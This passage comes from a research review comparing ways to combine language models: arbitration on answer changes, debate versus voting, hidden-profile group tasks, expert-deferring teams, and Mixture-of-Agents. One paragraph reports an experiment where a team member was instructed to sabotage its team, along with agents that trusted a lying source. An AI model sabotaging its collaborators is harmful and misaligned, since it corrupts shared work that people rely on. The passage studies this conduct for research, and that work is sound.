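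In their third test, the researchers extracted an answer from Qwen3-8B partway through its reasoning, at a point where the model was already confident, and then let it finish. When the early and final answers differed, they asked the model to choose between them, without labels and in balanced order. It chose the final answer in 97.7% of cases on MuSR and 95.1% on MMLU-Pro.

On MuSR, the later answer was not usually right, so preferring it was not reasonable. The percentages correspond to 43 disagreements. Only the earlier answer was right in 18 of them, and only the later one in 16. Qwen3-8B chose correctly in 15 of those 16 cases and in none of the 18. On MMLU-Pro, it chose correctly in 25 of the 26 cases where only the later answer was right, but in 1 of the 15 where only the earlier one was. It was almost completely confident in its wrong choices. These are small samples from one model,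 but the imbalance is too large to be chance.

*ARBITER* (2026) reports that when a model broadly reviewed its own samples, it often replaced majority answers that were already correct.

### Asking other models only when the answer changes

Shen and Yao propose a remedy called DIA, for disagreement-triggered independent arbitration. It uses a change of answer as a warning and asks other models for help:

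1. The base model produces a final answer and, if it becomes confident earlier, an intermediate one.
2. If there is no intermediate answer, or the two are the same, DIA returns the final answer.
3. If they differ, three other models solve the question. They do not see either answer, the base model's reasoning or each other's work.
4. If at least two of them agree on a new answer, DIA returns that. Otherwise it returns whichever of the base model's two answers has more support.

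One example asks for the smallest value of (x³ + 2y³ + 4z³)/(xyz) for positive x, y and z. Qwen3-4B's intermediate answer was 6, which is correct, but its final answer was 7, the value when all three numbers are equal. The other models answered 6, 7 and 6, so DIA returned 6.

The solvers don't see each other's answers because seeing a wrong one can make a panel that favors the correct answer switch to the wrong one. Suppose each solver is shown an answer, copies it with probability γ (gamma), and otherwise answers as usual. If the displayed answer is wrong, the correct answer's margin over it falls from Δ to (1 − γ)Δ − γ. If the margin starts at +0.1, copying just over 9% of the time makes it negative. Showing the correct answer would raise the margin, so sharing answers helps only if they are reliable enough.

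#### Gains and costs

The base models were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and the outside solvers were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o-mini. Across seven benchmarks, DIA beat the base model's ordinary reasoning in 12 of 14 settings. Both exceptions were on MATH, where the base models already scored at least 96%. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 73.8% with Qwen3-4B and from 72.5% to 75.0% with Qwen3-8B.

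The largest convincing gain was on MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several texts. Qwen3-4B's accuracy there rose from 59% to 66%, or 21 more correct answers out of 300. Some of the other gains were tiny, such as Qwen3-4B's one additional correct answer out of 200 on MuSR.

The gains on GPQA Diamond are larger than DIA could have produced. Qwen3-4B gained 8.6 points, or 17 of the 198 questions, but its two answers differed on only 4 questions. DIA can change an answer only where the two differ, so at least 13 of the 17 must have a different cause, perhaps a separate run of the base model. Qwen3-8B gained 4 questions, although its answers differed on only 2. On the other six benchmarks, the two models gained an average of 2.1 and 2.5 points.

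DIA asked the outside solvers about 17% of questions, but it used 2.6 to 2.7 times as many tokens as ordinary reasoning. Much of the increase comes from the base model, which produces both an early answer and a full solution. On GPQA, DIA used 2.63 times as many tokens even though it hardly ever called the solvers. Token counts also understate the computation required, since a token from a 70-billion-parameter model takes more computation than one from a small model. For a similar number of tokens, a user could take a vote over two or three samples from the base model, but Shen and Yao do not test this alternative. They compare DIA with a system in which four models read each other's answers before voting. DIA scored about one point higher on average and used 30% fewer tokens.

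#### Which parts matter

To test blind solving, Shen and Yao showed the outside models the base model's two full solutions and asked which was right. These reviewers had nearly the same preference as the base model, choosing the later answer in more than 90% of cases. On the 43 MuSR disagreements, they got 16 answers right, while blind solving got 24. Part of the advantage is that a blind solver can find an answer that neither solution contains. When the reviewers saw summaries of equal length, they chose the later answer much less often, in 69.8% of cases on MuSR and 61.7% on MMLU-Pro, which suggests that the length of the later solution had influenced them. However, their choices were hardly more accurate.

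Another test replaced the three outside solvers with three new samples from Qwen3-8B, which was also the base model:

| Test | Disagreements | Correct with three different models | Correct with three samples of Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 43 | 24 | 22 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 26 | 14 | 5 |
| MuSiQue | 106 | 58 | 26 |

Repetition did almost as well as a mixed panel on MuSR, but much worse on the other two tests, which both require combining facts from several texts. The gap on MuSiQue may be too large to come from shared errors alone. DIA gained 14 questions there, which implies that the base model's own final answers were right on about 44 of the 106 disagreements. Three new samples of the same model should do about as well, but their vote was right on only 26. The samples may have been run under different settings, or the totals may come from different runs, as on GPQA.

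Adding two more outside models to the panel brought no improvement on the three benchmarks where Shen and Yao tried it.

### Are the other models different, or just better?

A small base model can benefit from outside solvers simply because they are stronger. Llama-3.3-70B has almost nine times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash is a much newer model. This benefit is easy to confuse with the benefit of more varied mistakes, because either can make the truth margin positive and the vote succeed. With p = 0.4 and κ = 1, the margin is −0.2. Solvers that are right 60% of the time raise it to +0.2, even if their wrong answers still all agree. Solvers that are no more accurate but spread their mistakes over two answers raise it to +0.1. If strength is the cause, it would be simpler to use the stronger model alone.

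Shen and Yao do not report how well each solver does alone, so their results do not settle whether the mixed panel did better because its models were stronger or because they made different mistakes. On 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, the mixed panel solved every question that the Qwen3-8B panel solved, plus others. If the panels were equally strong but made different mistakes, each would probably solve some questions that the other missed, so greater strength explains the pattern at least as well. With the same solvers, DIA also improved Qwen3-Next-80B, from 66.0% to 68.5% on MuSR and from 76.9% to 78.0% on MMLU-Pro, which suggests that different mistakes do help. But these gains amount to 5 and 4 questions, and one of the solvers may still be stronger than the 80B model.

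*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) provides some evidence that the errors a model repeats in every sample often differ from one model to another, although models also share many errors. The question is whether a combination of models can use these differences to outperform its strongest member.

Ma and Zhang (2026) test this on 150 competition mathematics questions in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*. They take the majority answer from 16 samples of a base model and replace it only if enough of eight samples from a helper model agree on a different answer. The table shows the results when at least five of the eight must agree. R1-8B is a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek trained to imitate its larger R1 model.

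| Base model | Helper | Base alone | Helper alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | gpt-oss-20b | 69.6% | 81.3% | 76.7% |
| R1-8B | Qwen3-30B | 69.6% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B | 81.3% | 84.2% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | gpt-oss-20b | 84.2% | 81.3% | 84.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | R1-8B | 81.3% | 69.6% | 79.3% |

R1-8B gained up to 14 points from a helper, but the combination never beat the helper alone. Even a vote over the helper's eight samples did better without the 16 samples from R1-8B, at 78.0% for gpt-oss-20b and 84.0% for Qwen3-30B. The most promising pair was gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B, which are close in strength. With Qwen3-30B as the helper, they scored 1.8 points above Qwen3-30B alone, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.7 to +4.4, so the gain may be due to chance. Ma and Zhang did not test DIA itself, and mathematics may leave less room for differences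 in knowledge than factual questions do. Still, their results make the larger models' strength a likelier explanation than different knowledge for much of what a small model gains from them.

Drawing more samples from the same model rarely helps. Eight extra samples from the base model changed only 1% of the answers and raised accuracy by 0.7 points. In 31% of the cases where the original vote was wrong, at least five of the new samples repeated the wrong answer. Usually, no answer in these wrong-vote cases reached five votes.

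Anything that changes the distribution of answers, including a different prompt or sampling method, can change the sign of the margin. Shen and Yao's conclusion that only a different model can do this is therefore too strong. In the rearrangement problem, a method that drops some partial solutions and copies others raised the number of correct samples from 4 to 15 out of 16 with the same model.

Running code can also help. Ma and Zhang had the base model write eight programs for each question and ran them. Replacing the voted answer only when at least six programs agreed on a different one raised accuracy by 2.6 points and lost no correct answers. In a separate test with gpt-oss-20b, running the programs raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while asking the model to predict what the same programs would print changed no answers. The 3.3-point gain came from only five different questions, but it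 suggests that a model can correct some of its own mistakes when it gets a result it did not have to generate itself.

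## Different models exchanging their reasoning

Shen and Yao kept their outside solvers from seeing the base model's answer, because a model that reads a wrong answer may copy it. Many researchers have instead let models read each other's reasoning, hoping that a good argument will correct a mistake. Unlike a vote, a discussion can pass on a fact that only one model has learned, and it can reach a correct answer that no model gave at first.

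### Brainstorming between two models

Brainstorming, the method that Qin and colleagues propose, usually combines two different models and has four steps:

1. Each model answers the question independently and explains its reasoning.
2. If the answers differ, each model gets the question again along with the other's reasoning, and answers again.
3. As soon as both models give the same answer in the same round, the program stops and returns that answer.
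4. If they still disagree after eight rounds, the program returns the most frequent answer from all the rounds.

From the third round on, the prompt includes only the first and latest rounds. Keeping more of the discussion did not help. On GSM8K's arithmetic problems, one pair of models scored 54.1% with only the latest round and between 50.3% and 52.2% with three to seven rounds.

The main tests, from 2024, used three open models with about 7 billion parameters each. MMLU has exam questions from 57 subjects, and the two ARC sets have school science questions.

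| Method | MMLU | GSM8K | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan alone | 45.3% | 29.0% | 70.4% | 50.8% |
| Mistral alone | 46.2% | 45.9% | 70.6% | 60.4% |
| Qwen alone | 49.3% | 51.1% | 66.4% | 55.3% |
| Vote of all three | 54.6% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 64.9% |
| Baichuan with Baichuan | 45.9% | 32.4% | 72.8% | 53.3% |
| Mistral with Mistral | 51.4% | 48.9% | 80.4% | 69.5% |
| Qwen with Qwen | 54.8% | 58.6% | 80.1% | 66.4% |
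| Baichuan with Mistral | 52.5% | 47.8% | 80.3% | 66.1% |
| Qwen with Baichuan | 53.2% | 54.1% | 81.4% | 64.0% |
| Qwen with Mistral | 56.7% | 56.5% | 85.8% | 73.7% |

Every mixed pair beat both of its members on every test. But Qin and colleagues measure gains against the average of the two members. On GSM8K, they report a gain of 14.1 points for Qwen with Baichuan, because Baichuan's 29.0% lowers the average to about 40%. The pair scored 3.0 points higher than Qwen alone. The next table shows the GSM8K gains recalculated over the best member, and over the better model in discussion with a copy of itself. Its last row comes from a second set of tests with two commercial models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini Pro.

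| Mixed pair on GSM8K | Gain over average member | Gain over best member | Difference from best member paired with its copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen with Mistral | +8.0 | +5.4 | −2.1 |
| Qwen with Baichuan | +14.1 | +3.0 | −4.5 |
| Baichuan with Mistral | +10.4 | +1.9 | −1.1 |
| GPT-3.5 with Gemini Pro | +1.2 | +0.2 | −0.6 |

In all four cases, pairing the better model with a copy of itself worked better than pairing it with a different model. Two copies of Qwen scored 58.6%, more than any mixed pair of the small models. A copy has the same training data, so the pair's 7.5-point gain over a single Qwen must come from the extra samples and a second look at the problem. The same causes probably explain part of the mixed pairs' gains.

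Different training seems to matter more for questions of fact. Qwen paired with Mistral beat two copies of either model by 1.9 points on MMLU, 5.4 on ARC-Easy and 4.2 on ARC-Challenge. In one published transcript, for example, two copies of Baichuan failed on a history question that Baichuan and Mistral together answered correctly. In another, neither Qwen nor Mistral produced the necessary fact, even after several rounds of discussion. Across the three mixed pairs and four tests, however, the mixed pair beat two copies of the better model in only 5 of 12 comparisons. GPT-3.5 paired with Gemini Pro did so by 0.1 points on MMLU and 1.5 on ARC-Challenge.

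Brainstorming also produces more answers than the single-model baseline, up to 16 from two models in eight rounds compared with one. Qin and colleagues did not compare brainstorming with self-consistency, so their results don't show what 16 independent answers would achieve. Their only voting baseline takes one answer from each of the three models. Qwen with Mistral beat that vote on all four tests, but the vote beat the other two pairs on both MMLU and GSM8K.

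### Adding stated confidence

*RECONCILE* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023) organizes a discussion between three commercial models: ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude 2. Each model gives an answer, an explanation and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Then, in up to three rounds of discussion, each model reads the others' explanations, grouped by answer, and their confidence scores. The prompt also contains a few sample questions that another model first got wrong, then got right after reading a human's explanation. These samples are meant to teach each model what kind of argument convinces the others.

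The final answer comes from a weighted vote. The program adjusts each model's confidence, which tends to be too high, and uses the result as the weight of that model's vote. The answer with the highest total weight wins. If two models answer "yes" with weights of 0.3 each and the third answers "no" with a weight of 0.8, the final answer is "no".

Claude 2 was the best member on all five of the main benchmarks, and the discussion beat it by 5.3 to 8.0 points. Much of that lead depended on the prompt. With eight worked examples, Claude 2 came within 0.6 points of the group on GSM8K and 1.3 on AQuA, a set of algebra questions. Chen and colleagues also compared the group with self-consistency, but they sampled answers from ChatGPT, which was weaker than Claude 2. Self-consistency raised ChatGPT's accuracy on AQuA from 44.7% to 60.3%, so it might have helped Claude 2 as well.

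The parts of the method were tested on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, that take several unstated steps to answer.

| Version | Accuracy on StrategyQA |
|---|---|
| Weighted vote before any discussion | 74.3% |
| Full method | 79.0% |
| Without stated confidence | 77.7% |
| Without grouping the answers | 76.7% |
| Without the human explanations | 74.5% |
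| Three copies of ChatGPT | 72.2% |

Confidence added only 1.3 points. The human explanations mattered more, because without them the group did about as well after the discussion as before. On this benchmark, most of the benefit may come from human-written examples rather than from the exchange between models. But such examples cannot explain all of the method's gains, because the group also beat Claude 2 by 8.0 points on a set of questions about dates that had no human explanations.

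Chen and colleagues conclude from the last row that using different models matters most. But ChatGPT was the weakest of the three on StrategyQA, so replacing Bard and Claude 2 with copies of it made the group weaker as well as less varied. The samples were also small, at 100 questions per benchmark, so a score near 79% has a standard error of about 4 points. However, Chen and colleagues found similar trends on two full test sets.

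### How much of the gain is plain voting

Most research on discussion has used copies of one model, in a format called multi-agent debate that Du and colleagues introduced in 2023. The copies answer independently, read each other's answers, revise their own for a few rounds, and then vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested what the revising adds by comparing debates between five copies of a model with a vote on the copies' first answers. That vote takes less computation than any debate, since every debate begins by generating those first answers.

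| Model | One answer | Vote without debate | Best of nine kinds of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

These are averages over seven benchmarks. For Qwen, debate's whole deficit comes from one of them, a set of arithmetic problems on which voting scored 99% and the best-scoring kind of debate scored 76%. On the other six, debate scored 73.4% and voting 73.2%. For Llama, voting was still 2.3 points ahead when the arithmetic problems were excluded. Longer debates were usually no better, and Qwen's accuracy on the arithmetic problems fell to 67% after five rounds.

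#### Why reading other answers may not help

Choi and colleagues explain the result with a mathematical model that resembles drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each of five members has an urn with 6 balls for the correct answer and 4 for a wrong one. Each member answers by drawing a ball and putting it back. It then adds one matching ball to its urn for each of the five answers, including its own. On average, 3 of the 5 new balls are for the correct answer, so the expected share is 9 out of 15, which is still 60%. A particular debate can drift toward the truth or away from it, but the expected share stays the same, a property that makes the process a martingale.

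The final vote can still become less accurate, because models that have read each other's answers are no longer independent. If five models are each right 60% of the time, a majority of them will be right 68% of the time if they answer independently, but only 60% of the time if they always end up agreeing.

The urn model assumes that members count answers and ignore the quality of the arguments, which discussion is supposed to bring in. In the experiments, the average accuracy of the five members stayed roughly flat from round to round, so the assumption seems about right for these small models. Choi and colleagues also tried making members more likely to keep or adopt the majority answer. This raised Qwen's average from 73.3% to 76.3%, slightly below the 76.9% from voting without debate.

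Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula that allows good arguments to be more persuasive than bad ones. Let p be the members' accuracy before a round, a the probability that a wrong member becomes right during it, and b the probability that a right member becomes wrong. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − p)a − pb

Suppose a share p of the members start with the right answer, and in each round a wrong member switches to the right answer with probability a, while a right member switches to a wrong one with probability b. Accuracy then rises if p is below a/(a + b) and falls if p is above it. If a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, the threshold is 75%. After one round, an initial accuracy of 60% rises to 66%, but an initial accuracy of 90% falls to 84%, because wrong members are only three times as likely to switch, and right members outnumber them nine to one. Discussion can therefore raise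 accuracy on hard questions and lower it on easy ones, even if the better argument usually persuades members. The formula assumes that a and b are fixed, but in practice they probably depend on how many other members are right.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also compared the results of nine published studies of systems in which models communicate. In 123 comparisons, the system beat a single answer from one model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the baseline was repeated sampling. Against baselines with repeated sampling or a similar budget, the systems scored 4.2 points lower on average.

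#### Debate between different models

Copies of one model have little new information to exchange, so these results could be too pessimistic about groups of different models. Choi and colleagues did not test this, because their varied groups were copies of Qwen with different roles, such as doctor or programmer.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested debate between different models. It formed 80 teams of three open models from different families or generations. Each team debated for three rounds, producing nine answers, and was compared with a vote over nine independent answers from the same three models. Across four benchmarks of arithmetic, exam and common-sense questions, debate averaged 88.4% and the vote 89.4%, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.5 to 1.6 points in the vote's favour.

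Different models corrected each other more often than copies of one model did. When most of a team was wrong in the first round, mixed teams reversed the majority in 63.7% of cases, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies. Another model's reasoning therefore seems to be useful, but taking a vote among the same number of independent answers worked at least as well. Almost all the benefit of discussion came from the first exchange. In a test with ten mixed teams, average accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% when the members read each other's answers once, and three more rounds added nothing. Qin and colleagues, however, had found gains up to about the fourth round.

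In separate tests with copies of one model, debate and voting produced about the same amount of new text, but debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total because the copies repeatedly reread each other's answers. Some transcripts also grew longer than the model could process, and the software cut them off without warning. Debate scored 1.8 points below voting before this error was fixed and tied with it afterward. Earlier studies with the same undetected problem may have underestimated debate.

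Ferreira and colleagues used models small enough to make mistakes on these benchmarks. Most had 32 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models may be better at judging an argument.

### When each member has different information

In all of these tests, every member saw the same question and nothing else. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that discussion then cannot add information about the answer, although it can still help by giving models more time to work with what they have. This argument applies only to information in the prompt. Discussion can still pass on a fact that only one model learned in training, which may be why Qwen and Mistral did well together on science questions. The case for discussion is clearest when each member has read different documents.

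Psychologists study this case with hidden profiles. *Consilience* (2026) traces the design to experiments by Stasser and Titus in 1985. Everyone in a group receives the same set of facts, which favor a wrong choice. Each person also receives facts that nobody else has, and the group can find the right choice only by combining these. A 2012 review of such studies found that people spent much more time on the shared facts, and that they chose correctly less often than groups in which everyone had all the facts.

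Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built a set of 65 such tasks called HiddenBench. In one, four agents must choose where to evacuate people: West City, East Town or North Hill. (An agent here is one running copy of a model.) The shared facts make North Hill look worst, because a mudslide blocks its walking trails and its school offers no privacy. Each agent also has one private fact:

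- The river is just below the level of the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which also has a road. No single fact is enough to determine the answer, so an agent may not realize that the fact it holds is important.

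Li and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, with each group made up of copies of a single model. After discussion, agents chose the right option 30.1% of the time on average, compared with 80.7% for a single agent given all the facts. The best groups, copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%, while GPT-5 Nano gained nothing from discussion. Models that did better alone did not reliably do better in groups.

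To find the cause, the researchers ran variations with GPT-4.1 on three of the tasks.

| Groups of GPT-4.1 | Right choices |
|---|---|
| Before discussion | 0.8% |
| After discussion | 23.3% |
| After discussion, with a prompt that says members have different facts | 36.7% |
| After discussion, with an instruction to share all information | 46.7% |
| After discussion, with one member instructed to dissent | 49.2% |
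| After discussion, with every fact disclosed at the start | 96.7% |
| One agent with all the facts | 73.3% |

The agents could use the facts once they had them, but they mentioned them too late or not at all. Many agreed on the option that the shared facts favored before anyone brought up the private ones. One dissenter helped by delaying that agreement, but groups with two or more dissenters did worse than groups with one. Longer discussion did not solve the problem, since accuracy was 23.3% after 15 rounds and 13.3% after 20. People have the same difficulty. On these three tasks, human participants were right 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% when they had all the facts from the start.

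A newer experiment suggests that this weakness may not be permanent. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents discussed two options in situations such as hiring, investing or buying property, then voted between them. Anthropic ran 400 episodes for each of its models and reports the results by model, which implies that each group consisted of copies of one model.

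Groups of Claude Mythos 5 gave the better option a majority in about 85% of episodes, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. If four agents voted by tossing coins, the better option would get at least three votes in 31% of episodes, so most of the other models did little better than chance, or worse. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Anthropic says results improved with the model's general ability, but does not explain why Mythos 5 was so far ahead. Neither Anthropic nor Li and colleagues report results for groups that mix different models, so it is unclear whether one model that asks good questions could get the others to share their facts.

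### Teams that compromise with their expert

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), a study from Stanford, Emory University and Apple, tested whether a team of models follows a member that has all the relevant information. In one task, a classic from psychology, the team ranks 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon. The error is the sum of the differences between each item's rank and its rank in NASA's list. Each team had four members (four copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, four of GPT-4o-mini, or two of each) and discussed for four rounds.

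When one member received NASA's reasoning, its own ranking had an average error of 15.0, but its team's error was 25.1. Telling the team who the expert was made no difference (the error was 25.4), even though the prompt instructed everyone to start from the expert's ranking and avoid compromise. When all four members had NASA's reasoning, the error was 16.2. The harm therefore came mainly from members who lacked the information but still influenced the result, rather than from discussion itself.

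Pappu and colleagues used another model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, to label the behavior in the transcripts. In one, the expert explained why a heating unit should not move up the list, and another member proposed eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more had larger errors relative to their expert (a correlation of 0.55), while teams that deferred more had smaller ones (−0.44). The researchers suspect that training models to be agreeable encourages compromise, but they did not test this. Larger teams also fell further behind their expert.

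The same habit offers some protection against sabotage. When one member received the worst possible ranking and instructions to sabotage the team, the result hardly changed. This creates a dilemma, since a team that followed any confident member would also follow a saboteur. Anthropic describes a similar dilemma about trust. Its models fail in hidden-profile tasks partly because they give too little weight to a lone dissenter, but in another experiment some trusted a lying source too much. Making them more trusting in general would help with the first problem but worsen the second.

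Most exam questions, unlike rankings, leave no room for a compromise. Pappu and colleagues tested teams of four different models on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many fields. The models all came from OpenAI and Anthropic and included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Discussion | Best member | Discussion with expert named | Oracle |
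|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83% | 86% | 86.5% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 73% | 76% | 78% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 44% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14% | 28% | 29% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 61% | 63% | 73.5% | 75% | 79.0% |

According to the study's summary, teams score up to 41.1% lower than their expert. The researchers define the expert separately for each question as a member that gets it right, so this figure compares the teams' 28% on Humanity's Last Exam with the oracle's 47.5%. The teams fell short of the best single model by at most 2 points on four benchmarks and by 10.5 points on MATH-500.

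Teams whose prompt named an expert beat their best member on four of the five benchmarks, but no user could achieve this in practice because choosing the expert required the answer key. Whenever any member had the correct answer, the prompt named one that did. Even with this hint, the teams scored 2 to 12 points below the oracle.

Discussion beat a plain vote on all five benchmarks, unlike in the tests by Choi and by Ferreira. One likely reason is that the models were so unequal. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 scored 29% and the other three between 12.5% and 15%, so a vote often went against GPT-5 when it was right. In a discussion, GPT-5 could explain its answer and persuade some of the others to change theirs. Discussion doubled the team's score from 14% to 28%, but GPT-5 alone matched that with a fraction of the calls.

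## Mixing several models or repeating the best one

A program can collect drafts from models and give them to one more model, which writes a new answer, instead of having the models debate. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, did this with drafts from six different models. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, got better results when every draft came from the strongest model. They disagree about whether other models add anything that more drafts from the best one would not.

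### How Mixture-of-Agents works

Mixture-of-Agents arranges models in layers:

1. In the first layer, several models, called proposers, answer the question independently.
2. Each model in the next layer reads the question and all of those answers, then writes its own.
3. The last layer has a single model, the aggregator, and the user sees only its answer.

The prompt for the later layers includes a warning that some of the responses may be biased or incorrect and an instruction to write a better answer rather than copy one.

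Unlike a vote, an aggregator can combine parts of several drafts into an answer that no member gave. In one published example, about how to become an author, a GPT-4 judge gave the six drafts preference scores between 0 and 0.16 and the merged answer 0.33. Merging also works for essays and other long texts, where voting fails because no two answers match. But an aggregator can also discard a correct answer or add a mistake.

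The main version used six open models in three layers, which took 13 calls. Wang and colleagues tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 typical user requests. A GPT-4 judge compares each response with one from a fixed GPT-4 model, and the score is the win rate, corrected for length. The mixture scored 65.1%, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o and 51.3% for WizardLM, the strongest of the six models. It scored 9.25 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, slightly below GPT-4 Turbo's 9.31. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, but researchers still dispute the reason for the gain.

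Wang and colleagues credit diversity. With two layers and the same aggregator, six drafts from different models scored 61.3%, and six drafts from one model scored 56.7%. However, they also report the score with each model as the only proposer:

| Source of the drafts | Win rate |
|---|---|
| WizardLM | 63.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 60.6% |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 56.7% |
| dbrx | 55.1% |
| Mixtral | 54.8% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 53.3% |
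| All six models | 61.3% |

The matching figure of 56.7% suggests that the model repeated in the first comparison was Qwen1.5-110B. The mixture scored higher than the 57.4% average of the six single-model versions, but lower than WizardLM repeated.

### Self-MoA: repeating the strongest model

Li and colleagues' version, Self-MoA, samples the strongest model several times and passes the drafts to an aggregator. With six drafts from WizardLM and the same aggregator as before, it scored 65.7% on AlpacaEval, compared with 59.1% for a two-layer mixture that also took seven calls. The three-layer mixture scored 65.4% but took 13 calls. WizardLM's drafts also did better than the mixture's, by 60.2% to 53.8%, when the aggregator chose the most consistent draft instead of merging them.

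In a second experiment, Li and colleagues tried 13 ways of dividing six drafts among three small specialist models: Qwen2-7B for general knowledge, DeepSeek-Coder for code and Qwen2-Math for mathematics. CRUX tests whether a model can predict the input or output of short Python functions.

| Method | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer from the specialist | 66.2% | 49.5% | 69.6% |
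| Best of the 13 mixtures on that test | 68.9% | 47.0% | 67.6% |
| Self-MoA with Qwen2-7B as aggregator | 69.0% | 50.8% | 68.4% |
| Self-MoA with the specialist as aggregator | 69.0% | 52.6% | 69.8% |

On code and mathematics, every mixture scored below a single answer from the specialist. Self-MoA did better, although in mathematics its best version scored only 0.2 points above the single answer.

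Choosing the right specialist requires knowing what kind of question is being asked. Li and colleagues also considered an unlabeled mix of questions from all three tests. Repeating DeepSeek-Coder, the best model on average, then scored 59.7%, while two of the 13 mixtures scored 59.9% and 60.0%. These differences are tiny, and the two mixtures could be picked out only once the results were known. Still, repetition loses most of its advantage in this setting, which resembles that of a user who asks many kinds of questions.

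#### Quality against diversity

Li and colleagues explain their results with a regression over about 70 sets of drafts per test, which differed in their models and sampling temperature:

score = α × quality + β × diversity + constant

Quality is the proposers' average accuracy. Diversity is the effective number of different answers among the six drafts, from 1 if they are all alike to 6 if they have nothing in common. Both are measured in standard deviations, so α and β are the points gained when quality or diversity, respectively, rises by one standard deviation.

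| Test | α (quality) | β (diversity) | Net effect of one more unit of diversity and one less of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.6 | 1.8 | −0.7 |
| CRUX | 4.5 | 1.4 | −3.1 |
| MATH | 4.7 | 2.8 | −1.9 |

Diversity helped when quality stayed the same. But in this pool, adding different models usually meant adding weaker ones, and the lower quality hurt more than the diversity helped. The exact numbers depend on the pool. On CRUX, for example, the three models' accuracies ranged from 28% to 50%, so one standard deviation of quality is a large difference.

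### A small example of the trade-off

Suppose the strongest model answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly and repeats its mistakes in every sample. Sampling it repeatedly then leaves the score at 80. If two helper models, each correct with probability q, also get one vote each, the majority differs from the strongest model only when both helpers disagree with it. If all mistakes are independent, the vote on average corrects 20q² of the strongest model's mistakes and overturns 80(1 − q)² of its correct answers.

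| Accuracy of each helper | Vote if all mistakes are independent | Vote if the helpers also fail on all 20 questions the strongest model fails |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 86.3% | 79.7% |
| 66.7% | 80.0% | 77.8% |
| 60% | 74.4% | 75.0% |

The helpers break even at two thirds. More generally, independent helpers improve the vote if

(q/(1 − q))² > p/(1 − p)

where p is the accuracy of the strongest model. At p = 0.9, each helper has to be right more than 75% of the time. Helpers can therefore be weaker than the best model and still be useful, but only if they fail on different questions. In the last column they never correct it, so they can only do harm.

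### What happens when the models are about equally good

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested whether mixing models beats repeating the best one once weak models are excluded. On MMLU-Pro's exam questions, Chen compared repeated samples from the best model with answers from a group of six models whose accuracies ranged from 74% to 86.5%. Each side had three separate answers per question. Chen drew nine samples so that larger comparisons would not reuse the same ones, and measured the correlation between models on samples that were not used in the comparison.

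The correlation of errors, written ρ (rho), was 0.80 between samples of the best model and 0.42 between different models. The standard formula for the variance of an average, which Chen also uses, turns this into an effective number of votes:

effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With k = 3 answers, repeating the best model gives 1.15 effective votes and the mixed group gives 1.63. However many answers are added, the number of effective votes cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.25 for repetition and 2.38 for the mixed group.

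The mixed group scored higher by an average of 2.7 points over 60 random divisions of the samples, with a range of 1.0 to 5.0. One favorable division gave an advantage of 5.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 9.0), but Chen uses the average as the main result. On MATH-500, where the correlation between models was higher (0.59), the advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant. In smaller groups of similar models, the gain tended to be larger when the correlation was lower, but this trend was not significant either.

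Chen describes the mechanism as "supported in one regime, not established", which seems right. The positive result comes from one group of models on one test, and another way of combining the answers gave a smaller, non-significant gain. The models were also only loosely matched in quality, although this probably worked against the mixed group, which was compared with the best model. The theory behind the test concerns averages and votes, so the result may not carry over to an aggregator that writes a new answer. When models were not matched in quality, votes among three models from Chen's pool averaged 10 points below the best of the three on MMLU-Pro.

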